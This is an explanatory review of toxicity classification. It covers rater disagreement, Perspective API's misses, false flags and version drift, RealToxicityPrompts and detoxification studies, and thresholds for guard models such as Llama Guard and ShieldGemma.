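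To study this disagreement, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. They recruited the raters through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each person saw 20 random comments, and five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Raters also gave reasons for any toxic rating, and said whether they would want to see the comment and whether it should be allowed online. The filters the team tested have probably changed a lot since, but the ratings are public and researchers still use them.

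### How far people disagreed

The median rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, "slightly" or "moderately" toxic for 39%, and "very" or "extremely" toxic for 8%. Only 15% of comments received the same rating from all five people. Nearly all of those must have been rated "not at all toxic", because 28% of the comments with that median were unanimous, and 28% of 53% is about 15%.

These figures overstate everyday disagreement. Kumar and colleagues chose comments by their Perspective API scores and took half of them from between 0.5 and 0.8, which included the scores where people in a pilot had agreed least. Only 5% of the comments scored 0.9 or more. On the five-point scale, ratings of "very toxic" and "extremely toxic" also count as a disagreement, although either might justify removal.

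With other traits held constant, people who had been targets of toxic comments had 1.48 times the odds of calling a comment toxic as people who had not, and LGBTQ+ people had 1.64 times the odds of people who were not LGBTQ+. For example, someone who calls 20% of comments toxic has odds of 0.25, and multiplying by 1.64 gives 0.41, or 29% of comments. The largest effect was for people who said religion was very important to them, who had 1.84 times the odds of those who said it was not important. Conservatives and liberals hardly differed. People who had seen toxic comments before were less likely to call new ones toxic, perhaps because they had got used to them.

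Finding a comment toxic is also different from wanting it removed. About 30% of participants never chose removal, including some who had rated a comment "extremely toxic". Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, reanalysed the ratings and found that women wanted removal slightly more often than men for the same comments (33% against 30%), although they did not rate the comments as more toxic.

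### Instagram's misses and Perspective API's false flags

In December 2019, Instagram began warning users before they posted a comment similar to ones people had reported for abuse. Kumar and colleagues posted 200 of their rated comments by hand to an account with no audience. For 150 of them, the median rating was "very toxic" or worse, meaning at least three of the five raters chose one of the scale's top two points. The warning appeared for 41 of those 150 (27%). It never appeared for the other 50, which had a median below "slightly toxic".

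Instagram did not show its scores, so nobody outside the company can tell how close the other 109 comments came to a warning. The lack of false flags suggests that Instagram set a high threshold and has some room to lower it. But the test included only 50 harmless comments, and a filter that wrongly flagged 2% of such comments would have about a 36% chance of flagging none of them. The researchers found no common theme in the comments that Instagram missed.

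Perspective API had the opposite problem at the top of its scale. Only about half of the comments it scored at 0.9 or more had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or higher, the researchers' cutoff for toxicity. A lower cutoff would have made the service look better, since this one counted comments that most people found only slightly toxic as harmless. Among the 100 comments that Perspective API had overrated most, the researchers found that 82% contained profanity the participants didn't mind.

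The service also missed a lot. Kumar and colleagues give its accuracy for each band of scores, and from this one can work out what share of each band the raters called toxic:

| Perspective API score | Share that raters called toxic | Harmless comments per toxic one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 51% | 1 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 37% | 2 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 24% | 3 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 15% | 6 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 7% | 13 |
| 0.0–0.1 | 2% | 49 |

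More than 40% of the toxic comments in the sample scored below 0.7. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 would have added about three false flags for each additional toxic comment caught, which many sites could accept if a moderator reviewed the flags. Lowering it to 0.2 would have added far more false flags per catch. Of the 100 comments that Perspective API underrated most, 39 were attacks on people's identity, similar to the implicit hate it missed in later audits.

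### A threshold for each person

Kumar and colleagues tried to improve the decisions by changing only the threshold applied to Perspective API's scores, without retraining the model. They turned each participant's answers into a yes or no on whether that person wanted to see the comment. They then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on all the ratings together and looked for the highest F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are. Several shared thresholds between 0.18 and 0.49 did equally well, with an accuracy of 37%. They then repeated the search for each participant using only that person's ratings. Participants who had not wanted to filter out any comments got a threshold of 1.

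The median personal threshold was 0.61, and average accuracy rose by 31 percentage points to 68%. The 86% gain in the paper's abstract is the same increase in relative terms.

However, the baseline is very weak, since 37% accuracy is worse than a coin toss. The shared threshold did so badly because the researchers chose it for its F1, which can favour flagging far too many comments. Judging by the published precision and accuracy, giving every comment the same verdict would have been right roughly 60% of the time, so 68% is a modest improvement. Even that improvement may be overstated, since the paper describes no test on ratings held back from the fitting, and with so few comments per person, a threshold can fit chance patterns in the sample.

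Group thresholds helped much less, because people within a group differed too much for one threshold to suit them. The paper's introduction gives a 22% gain in accuracy per demographic group over the shared threshold, but the detailed results range from a small loss for thresholds by race to a 20.6% gain for thresholds by age. Separate thresholds by LGBTQ+ status did not improve accuracy, even though LGBTQ+ participants called more comments toxic on average.

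A personal threshold also can't change the order in which a classifier ranks comments. Suppose a reader enjoys swearing but is hurt by stereotypes about her religion. If the classifier scores cheerful swearing at 0.8 and the stereotypes at 0.2, any threshold that hides the stereotypes will also hide the swearing.

Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, tried to solve this problem by giving each person ten thresholds, for things such as insult, violence and dehumanisation, and having language models use them to judge comments. They built profiles of 100 raters from a hate-speech dataset. Averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, F1 was 61.8% for a universal filter, 74.5% for one model using personal profiles and 81.5% for a team of models using them. But the 1,702 test cases average 17 per rater, and each rater had labelled only 10 to 25 comments, so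 the test probably reused ratings that had shaped the profiles. In a separate experiment with held-back ratings, the personal filters still did better than the universal one. However, an ordinary classifier with no personal settings had reached 80.5% on the same dataset in earlier work, which suggests that much of the gain arose because the universal filter was poor.

Personal filters may also work worst for the people with the most unusual views. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 methods of predicting individuals' ratings on 46 datasets. Prediction errors were larger for people who disagreed more with other raters. People who had supplied more ratings did not get significantly better predictions.

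*Take the Power Back* (2026) cites a 2023 survey of 984 US adults, by Jhaver and Zhang, in which people preferred personal moderation tools to decisions by the platform. But a personal filter hides a threat from one reader and leaves it up for everyone else. Gajewska and colleagues therefore want platforms to keep enforcing a common standard for severe toxicity and to reserve personal settings for cases that depend on context. Platforms would still have to decide what counts as severe.

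### Asking the people a comment targets

One answer is to give more weight to the people a comment is about. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts, three from members of the group the post was about and three from outsiders. The posts covered eight groups. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of them. Usually the outsiders saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw.

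Perspective API matched the members' labels 58.6% of the time, and OpenAI's moderation service matched them 63.6% of the time. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so calling every post harmless would have been right about 60% of the time. The same language model reached 75.2% when trained on members' labels and 74.9% when trained on everyone's, a difference of about two posts in a test set of 669.

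Members of a group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked Black, LGBTQ+ and female raters about posts containing slurs that some people in their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement ranged from 0.06 to 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. There were only 21 raters, all untrained, but the result makes it hard to treat any one member as speaking for the group.

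Choosing raters who match the population doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and Lee drew simulated teams of 20 moderators from Kumar's participants and had one team member, chosen at random, decide on each comment. They then measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity each group perceived. When men's share of the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With teams that matched the US population, Black participants still got less protection than other racial groups, and lesbian, gay and bisexual participants got less than everyone else.

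### Whether there is a fact to miss

Researchers used to treat disagreement between raters mostly as noise and removed it by taking a majority vote. As *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts, many now think that a text can be ambiguous, and some, known as perspectivists, want to keep every rater's judgment instead of reducing them to one label. On a strong version of this view, a contested comment has no true label, so a threshold can't miss it and can only give a result that matches some readers' judgments and not others'.

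There is good evidence that much of the disagreement is more than carelessness. In HateXplain, raters marked the words that led them to their label. Among posts that split raters between "hateful" and "offensive", *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found many pairs of raters who marked exactly the same words but chose different labels. These raters seem to have read the post the same way but drawn the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

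But disagreement shrinks when raters share a written standard. Three experienced raters in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) followed a rule that criticism of AI companies is not toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. Before any discussion, their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters. Two raters in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) used similar rules for fan communities of romance games and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. Kumar's participants had no such rules and were asked for their personal opinions, so their disagreement doesn't show that people would be equally divided over whether a comment breaks a particular rule.

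*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, draws a similar distinction. A single label makes sense if raters are applying a common rule, but not if the aim is to record the range of opinion. The strong perspectivist view is persuasive for comments that divide readers evenly, but much less so for a direct threat that almost everyone recognises. Kumar's sampling left few such comments in the data, so the results don't show that none exist.

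### A working test for "clearly harmful"

A text could count as clearly harmful if at least 18 of 20 raters judge that it breaks a written definition, without seeing the classifier's score or one another's answers. The exact numbers are a matter of choice, but five raters are too few. If 70% of people would call a comment harmful, five random raters will all call it harmful 17% of the time, while at least 18 of 20 will do so only about 4% of the time. A comment that 95% of people would call harmful meets the 18-of-20 threshold about 92% of the time. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) found that 20 ratings per comment were enough for a related purpose, tracing disagreements to groups of raters.

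If the text is about a particular group, at least five of the 20 raters should belong to it. Since only two raters can dissent, most of the raters from that group must agree for a text to pass. Some of the 150 comments in the Instagram test might not meet this standard, because they needed the votes of only three out of five raters to be included.

The test misses harm that only a few people can recognise. If all five members of a group understand a coded insult and the 15 outsiders don't, the text gets only five votes and fails the test. The comment about counting the spoons might fail in the same way. Such texts should go into a separate category, with the members' ratings recorded, rather than be filed as harmless. A live service could send them to human reviewers, much as *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) proposes for comments that raters strongly disagree about.

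Raters should also say separately how serious the harm is, because 20 people may all agree that a mild insult breaks the rules. They need to see the conversation if the meaning depends on it, and Kumar's participants could not. If raters use a written definition, whoever writes it makes part of the decision. When the definition covers only slurs and threats, 20 careful raters can all agree that a vicious stereotype is fine.

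## Perspective API as a grader of language models

Jigsaw built Perspective API to help moderators handle human-written comments. From 2020, researchers also used it to measure the toxicity of language models' output, and it soon became the standard tool for this. On a news site, readers can still report a harmful comment that scores below the threshold. But in a model evaluation, only outputs above the threshold count against the model, so a harmful output that scores below it makes the model look safer than it is.

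Jigsaw will run Perspective API until 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a stand-alone tool of this kind. After the service closes, nobody will be able to rescore a text with it to check a published result.

### What the score stood for

Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores attributes such as threats, insults, profanity and identity attacks, but most researchers use only the general toxicity score.

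That definition suits a language model less well than a newspaper that wants readers to keep talking to each other, because a model can write something that harms a person outside the conversation. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt the definition's central assumption, that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They add that the raters who labelled Jigsaw's training comments followed a looser rule, under which a comment only had to be rude to count as toxic.

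Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests for language models, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated. The two views can be reconciled, because what a score means depends on how common toxic text is in the collection. According to Jigsaw's 2017 documentation, the company fitted the scores to a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic, and on such a set 0.7 may well mean 70%. Toxic text is much rarer elsewhere. After correcting for prevalence, a score of 0.5 means only that a text is as likely to be toxic as the average text in the collection, which is a 4% chance if 4% of a model's outputs are toxic.

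### RealToxicityPrompts

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) is the benchmark that turned the comment filter into a grader. It measured how often a language model produces toxic text when it continues an ordinary sentence. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective API's scale, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts were themselves toxic, meaning they scored 0.5 or more.

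A model then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the API scored them all. Repeated sampling matters because a model picks its words partly at random, so one harmless continuation is little evidence of what it might write next time. This sampling also produces 2.5 million texts per model, far more than people could read.

Gehman and colleagues summarised the scores in two ways. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-3 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.52 and a toxicity probability of 50% on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 87% on toxic ones. The other four models, all from 2018 to 2020, did about as badly.

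A toxicity probability of 50% sounds as if half of the output were toxic, which is not the case. If every continuation has the same chance $p$ of reaching the threshold, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is

$$1-(1-p)^{25}.$$

This equals 50% when $p$ is about 2.7%. The true share of flagged continuations was probably higher, because some prompts provoke toxic text much more than others, but it could still have been far below half. By the same formula, if the API wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 22%.

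Expected maximum toxicity does not depend on a threshold, but the highest-scoring of the 25 continuations may not be the worst, because the score reflects how likely a text is to be toxic, not how bad it is. A continuation with a swear word can score higher than one that calmly argues for excluding a minority.

Gehman and colleagues checked the API against their own judgment on 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. Its scores correlated with their ratings at 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for GPT-2's texts. The API was therefore already less reliable on machine-written text, although 100 texts rated by three of the paper's authors are a small test.

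Other researchers adopted the method quickly. *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large Google model, used the same prompts and API. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) averaged four of the API's scores, but also used human raters because the scores were expected to miss nuance. Many later evaluations left out the human ratings. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective API's definition of toxicity and found that most models had low scores, with a few extreme cases. Models have become less abusive since GPT-3, but a model with a low score may still produce harmful text that is politely worded.

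### When people rated the detoxified models

Developers soon lowered their models' scores on the benchmark. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) combined three methods on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed training documents that Perspective API scored above a limit, 0.05 in the strictest version. They steered the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. They also let it write up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Together, the three methods reduced toxicity probability from 87% to 8% on toxic prompts and from 44% to 1% on the others.

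To check whether the outputs had really improved, the team had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per version of the model. High scores had become rare, so the team included many high-scoring continuations and corrected for this when calculating averages. On the whole, people also found the versions with lower API scores less toxic, so the outputs had improved.

However, people judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification got stronger. After the strongest measures, most of these continuations were false positives. Raising the benchmark's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 would not have fixed this problem.

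A classifier's precision falls as harmful text gets rarer, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. If it catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, about four in five of its flags are right when 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic. When detoxification has reduced those 100 to 5, only one in six is right. The remaining errors also have a pattern. Welbl and colleagues found that, for the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

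False flags of this kind can create differences in toxicity scores that human raters do not see. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, the same filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22%, compared with 14% for tweets in the English more typical of white Americans. Human raters gave the outputs average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference within the margins of error.

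The researchers focused on high scores, so their study shows more about false flags than about misses. Finding misses requires reading the outputs with low scores.

### Polite discrimination that scored below 0.3

In *They are uncultured*, Dammu, Jung and colleagues (2024) did this for conversations about hiring. They asked eight language models to continue a dialogue in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant. In half of the dialogues, the colleagues were white and the applicant was Black. In the other half, the colleagues were Brahmins, at the top of the Indian caste system, and the applicant was a Dalit, at the bottom. The prompt mentioned these identities but did not ask for anything hostile. Each model produced 30 conversations for each of four occupations under both sets of identities, for a total of 1,920.

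The researchers looked for seven kinds of harm, such as casting doubt on a group's competence or morals, treating it as a threat, or denying the applicant a fair chance at the job. Three experts, who between them had personal experience of caste in India and race in the United States, rated 100 of the conversations. They agreed much more than raters do in most studies of toxicity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. GPT-4-Turbo then labelled the full set, and its labels matched the experts' 76% to 93% of the time, depending on the kind of harm.

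By these labels, 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations contained at least one kind of harm. Both figures may be somewhat high, since one wrong label out of seven is enough to count a conversation as harmful. GPT-4-Turbo itself produced hardly any harmful conversations, while older open models such as Llama 2 produced many.

Perspective API scored most of the conversations below 0.3 on every attribute the team checked. Jigsaw's documentation recommended human review starting at 0.3, so even a cautious user would have let them through, and a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 would have passed nearly all the conversations. Detoxify, the open-source classifier, gave scores close to zero. The conversations contained no swearing or extreme words. In one, a speaker calmly objects to a Dalit teaching children.

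It is hard to say whether a lower threshold would have helped. The published comparison groups the scores by race and caste, not by the experts' verdicts, so it does not show how many harmless conversations a threshold of 0.1 would have flagged. The 2025 audit's results suggest that lowering the API's threshold would have caught many more short sentences of implicit hate. Lowering Detoxify's threshold would probably have helped much less, because its scores were near zero.

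The API may miss this harm partly because of how Jigsaw defines toxicity. It counts a text as toxic if it would drive someone out of the discussion, but the two colleagues are getting along well, and the person they are harming isn't part of the conversation. That doesn't explain the API's identity-attack score, though, which should respond to contempt for a caste or a race.

Perspective API's length limit may also have lowered its scores. According to earlier research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text. The hiring conversations could run to 512 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters. If the researchers submitted them whole, the API may have ignored most of the dialogue. Detoxify accepts longer texts and scored the conversations even lower, so the length limit cannot be the whole explanation.

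A later study, *ABLEIST* (2025), applied a similar design to disability. Six models wrote 2,820 hiring conversations. The researchers found harm to disabled candidates in the output of all six, but existing safety tools detected none of it.

### A chatbot that made its users uncomfortable

Hiring dialogues written for an experiment may not resemble what people encounter in practice. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies uninvited to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo, where millions of people could come across it. The researchers collected 3,946 usable exchanges from an account where users share the bot's replies. The average toxicity and insult scores from Perspective API were low.

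The average would be low even if the API had given a few vicious replies high scores, because the many friendly replies would pull it down. The researchers therefore reread replies whose recipients had sounded hurt or angry, especially those with low scores. They found jokes that went along with a user's despair and exaggerated praise that felt like mockery. The paper does not establish how common the harm was, because it does not count these cases and people who post their exchanges in public are likely to pick the strange ones.

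No threshold can reliably catch this kind of reply. The same cheerful sentence could be kind under a post about a concert and cruel under a post about a breakdown. The API scores the sentence without the post, so both replies get the same score.

Low scores for harmful text can even make the more harmful of two models look less toxic. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) compared two copies of a language model, one further trained on posts from r/Incels, a forum that Reddit banned in 2017, and the other on posts from a much less misogynistic forum for lonely people. The researchers could not get enough access to Perspective API, so they scored the outputs with Detoxify, which did not clearly separate the two models. When they compared the worst continuation of each prompt, the r/Incels model even scored as less toxic than the original model had before the extra training.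 A simple list of misogynist terms compiled by experts did pick out the r/Incels model. Such a list has obvious gaps, but it targets the relevant harm. The researchers call their results preliminary.

### How retraining moved the line

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective API, which was sensible, because slang changes and the early versions had known biases. But it did not number the versions, and it warned users that it could not announce every update. A researcher who sent the same text twice, a year apart, could get different scores without knowing why.

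In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

The full sentences show how far the line moved. Gehman and colleagues had chosen them so that each quarter of the scale held 25,000:

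| Perspective API score | Sentences in 2020 | Same sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75–1.0 | 25,000 | 5,228 |
| 0.5–0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.25–0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0–0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |

In 2020, a threshold of 0.5 split the sentences in half. By 2023, it took a threshold of about 0.25 to do the same, so anyone still using 0.5 was applying a much more lenient standard. The new scores may well have been better, since the old version flagged many harmless texts. Pozzobon and colleagues did not ask people to rate the prompts whose classification changed, so we can't tell from their data how many of the 10,000 were corrected false flags and how many were new misses.

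The change also affected comparisons between models. The Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), a public benchmark, used Perspective API to rank 37 models by the share of their outputs that were toxic. It kept each model's original scores, so models added at different times had been scored by different versions of the API. When the researchers rescored all the outputs in April 2023, about six months after HELM began, the results of 13 models changed and 24 models changed rank. An OpenAI model, text-curie-001, rose from 35th to 23rd because its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

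A jump of 12 places for a change of 1.7 percentage points also shows that the models' scores were close together and that ranks exaggerated the differences. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Changing scores were a bigger problem for detoxification research, because researchers often copied results from earlier papers instead of rescoring the texts. Expected maximum toxicity for one method, published only a few months earlier, dropped from 33.2% to 23.6% when the same outputs were rescored. A new method scored in 2023 could therefore have beaten the original 33.2% without being any better.

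Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their models' outputs and the date of scoring, and rescore all outputs before comparing models. The API's closure makes rescoring impossible. Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues released the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so future classifiers can still be compared with it on those texts.

### One tool at three stages

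In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues covered 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Researchers compared the API with other classifiers or with human labels in 83 of the papers, used it to study online discussion in 50, filtered training data with it in 29, and evaluated language models with it in 61. The other 18 papers were critiques.

The review's main argument rests on the last two uses. Suppose the API gives friendly sentences about gay people a score of 0.6 and polite insinuations about immigrants a score of 0.05. A developer removes everything above 0.5 from the training data, so the model is trained on few of the friendly sentences and all of the insinuations, and learns to write accordingly. The developer then grades the model's output with the same API, which flags almost none of it. The grade is good partly because the filter and the grader make the same mistakes.

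In some studies, researchers also used the API's labels to train new classifiers or detoxification methods. A classifier that copies the API's errors will then agree with the API more than one that avoids them. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the field narrowed its definition of toxicity to one product's threshold.

In their work on detoxifying language models, Welbl and colleagues filtered the training data with Perspective API because it came closest to what the benchmark would measure. They filtered outputs with a different classifier to avoid using the API to evaluate its own filtering. After the training data was filtered, the model became worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was greatest for text about some ethnic minorities and text in African-American English. The benchmark measured only toxicity, so filtering could only improve the model's score.

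The results still had some value despite the circular grading, because people who knew nothing of the API's scores agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic on average. The loop seems to have done the most damage late in the process, when obvious abuse had gone and developers were competing over the last few points. The review's counts describe papers rather than each model's history, so they do not show how many models went through both the filter and the grader. Hartmann and colleagues say that their evidence for the loop is qualitative, and that they did not measure how much the API's drift or the choice of threshold altered results.

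They also acknowledge that Perspective API has had much more scrutiny than its closed competitors, which may be worse. Jigsaw published documentation, training data and tests of its own model's bias, which made the API's failures unusually easy to find. The service was free, responded within about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. In tests on real social media posts, it did badly at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models. Researchers who chose it in 2020 had few better options, and the more serious mistake was to keep using it alone once its problems were well known.

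### Matching the human flag rate

Some of the disagreement between tools comes from the threshold and is easy to remove. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (October 2026) includes a clear demonstration on 1.25 million news comments. An earlier study had found that longer conversations are more toxic, using Perspective API, and had checked this with two other classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP. The 2026 paper measured how much the toxic share rises each time an article's comment section doubles in size, first with each classifier's usual rule and then with its threshold matched to the human flag rate:

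| Source of the labels | Comments flagged | Rise in toxic share per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 7.6% | 0.32 points |
| Detoxify, usual threshold | 3.8% | 0.15 points |
| IMSYPP, usual rule | 37.3% | 1.58 points |
| Detoxify, matched threshold | 7.6% | 0.32 points |
| IMSYPP, matched threshold | 7.6% | 0.34 points |

The two classifiers differed tenfold at their usual settings. With matched thresholds and no retraining, they agreed with each other and with the human raters.

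People who evaluate language models could use the same method. They would ask raters to judge a random sample of outputs, then set the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share as the raters did. They would repeat this whenever the classifier changed. If HELM had done so, a more lenient version of Perspective API would have led to a lower threshold instead of a sudden improvement in toxicity scores across models. The sample has to be large, however, because toxic outputs are rare. The threshold must also be the same for all the models in a comparison, because a model with its own threshold would just receive the toxicity rate that the raters had already found.

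A model can flag as many texts as the raters did and still flag the wrong ones. In the same paper, the researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic language model that tends to mistake direct address for hostility. When it labeled each comment as toxic or not, it flagged 12% of the harmless comments that had no "you" or related form, and 51% of those with four or more. On a smaller sample, the researchers had it rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged as many as the raters had. Harmless comments with four or more such words were still flagged about five times as often as those with none.

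At that matched threshold, the model's agreement with the raters was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa. Since the model and the raters each flagged 7.5% of the comments, this implies that the model caught only about 36% of the toxic comments and that about 64% of its flags were false. Replies deep in a thread use "you" more often, which raised the model's toxicity scores as discussions went on, while toxicity fell slightly according to the human labels. This bias did not appear in the same way in conversations with chatbots, so an evaluator cannot assume that an error measured on news comments will carry over to language model output.

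## Guard models for chatbots and the default threshold of 0.5

Comment classifiers such as Perspective API fit chatbots poorly. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained in *Llama Guard* that the existing services did not distinguish a user's request from a chatbot's reply, that each enforced one fixed policy, and that outsiders could not retrain them. Llama Guard, the model they built at Meta, was one of the first guard models, and many later ones follow its design.

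### From a written policy to a score

A guard model receives its task as text. For Llama Guard, the text has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot tells him to steal one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning.

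Before a language model writes a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The guard's score compares two of them:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{unsafe})+P(\text{safe})}.$$

If "unsafe" has a probability of 6%, "safe" has 54% and other words share the rest, the score is 6/(6 + 54), or 0.1. *ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper on Google's guard models, uses "Yes" and "No" instead. Its models check for one kind of harm at a time, and the highest score becomes the overall score.

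This design has a default threshold of 0.5. A developer who ignores the probabilities and takes the more likely answer, "safe" or "unsafe", flags every text that scores above 0.5.

An older classifier, trained only on labelled examples, "never actually sees the safety policy", as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains. It has to infer the policy from what the texts labelled unsafe have in common. A guard model receives the policy along with every text, so a developer can add or remove a category without retraining. To train Llama Guard to use the policy it is given, Inan and colleagues took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy and changed the correct answer to "safe". They had only 13,997 labelled prompts with responses, and they kept a quarter of these for testing. Of the prompts, 89 concerned suicide or self-harm.

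### Seven Southeast Asian languages

Most developers train and test their guard models in English. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested guard models and general-purpose language models in Indonesian, Malay, Burmese, Thai, Tamil, Tagalog and Vietnamese. The benchmark has 13,830 prompts and 7,810 responses, and every text in these languages has an English counterpart.

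The general part contains 600 prompts with responses from three older English benchmarks. Software translated these into each language, and bilingual annotators corrected the translations. For the second part, native speakers chose 1,338 topics from their own cultures and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in their language and in English.

For the third part, the researchers collected things people should not do in a particular country and turned each taboo into three requests: for content encouraging the act, for instructions, and for a text presenting it as the right thing to do. GPT-4o wrote the responses. Four annotators then judged whether each text was safe, which required it to be culturally appropriate for people living in that country. The researchers labelled a text "sensitive" if the annotators had no clear majority. Criticism of Thailand's royal family, for instance, seemed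 safe to some annotators and unsafe to others.

The table shows how well four systems ranked the prompts, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure does not depend on a threshold and is similar to the average precision used in the study of random tweets. In each cell, the first figure is for English and the second for the Southeast Asian languages.

| System | General | Cultural topics | Taboos |
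|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 86% / 83% | 97% / 95% | 52% / 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 94% / 90% | 97% / 96% | 57% / 47% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94% / 91% | 96% / 95% | 55% / 46% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 88% / 78% | 95% / 86% | 46% / 40% |

The guards handled references to local festivals or politicians well when the intent was plain. They did much worse on taboos, even in English, so their errors came from gaps in cultural knowledge as well as in language. Averaged over all the systems, performance on prompts was about 36 points lower for taboos than for the general part.

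Part of that drop comes from how average precision is calculated. Scoring texts at random gives an average precision equal to the share of texts that are harmful, and Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe, which leaves fewer harmful prompts in the taboo part. For responses, where they counted sensitive cases as harmful, the drop was only 21 points.

The same convention makes the benchmark's most alarming result harder to interpret. Llama Guard 3 8B misjudged over 99% of the pairs in which a safe prompt had a harmful response, often calling both texts safe. But some pairs are in this group because annotators disagreed about both the prompt and the response. The result is clearer for pairs in which both texts were harmful, where the guard called the response safe 41% of the time.

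### The best threshold was near 0.1

Tasawong and colleagues then varied the threshold for three models. ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B reached their highest F1 at about 0.1, and F1 fell as the threshold rose further. Changing the threshold made little difference for Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model that the researchers had prompted to act as a guard, and it tended to flag too much.

A short calculation shows why a peak at 0.1 is surprising. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of harmful texts. Flagging one more text, with probability $p$ of being harmful, adds $2p$ to the top on average and 1 to the bottom. This raises F1 only if

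$$p > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

With calibrated scores, the best threshold is therefore half the best F1, or 0.4 if the best F1 is 0.8. A calibrated guard whose F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1 would have a best F1 of only about 0.2, but these guards ranked most of the benchmark far too well to have an F1 that low. Many of the texts they scored between 0.1 and 0.4 must have been more likely to be harmful than their scores implied.

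If a paper reports that such a guard caught 60% of harmful prompts at 0.5, some of the other 40% are threshold misses, which the guard would catch at a lower threshold. Recall at a single threshold does not show how many.

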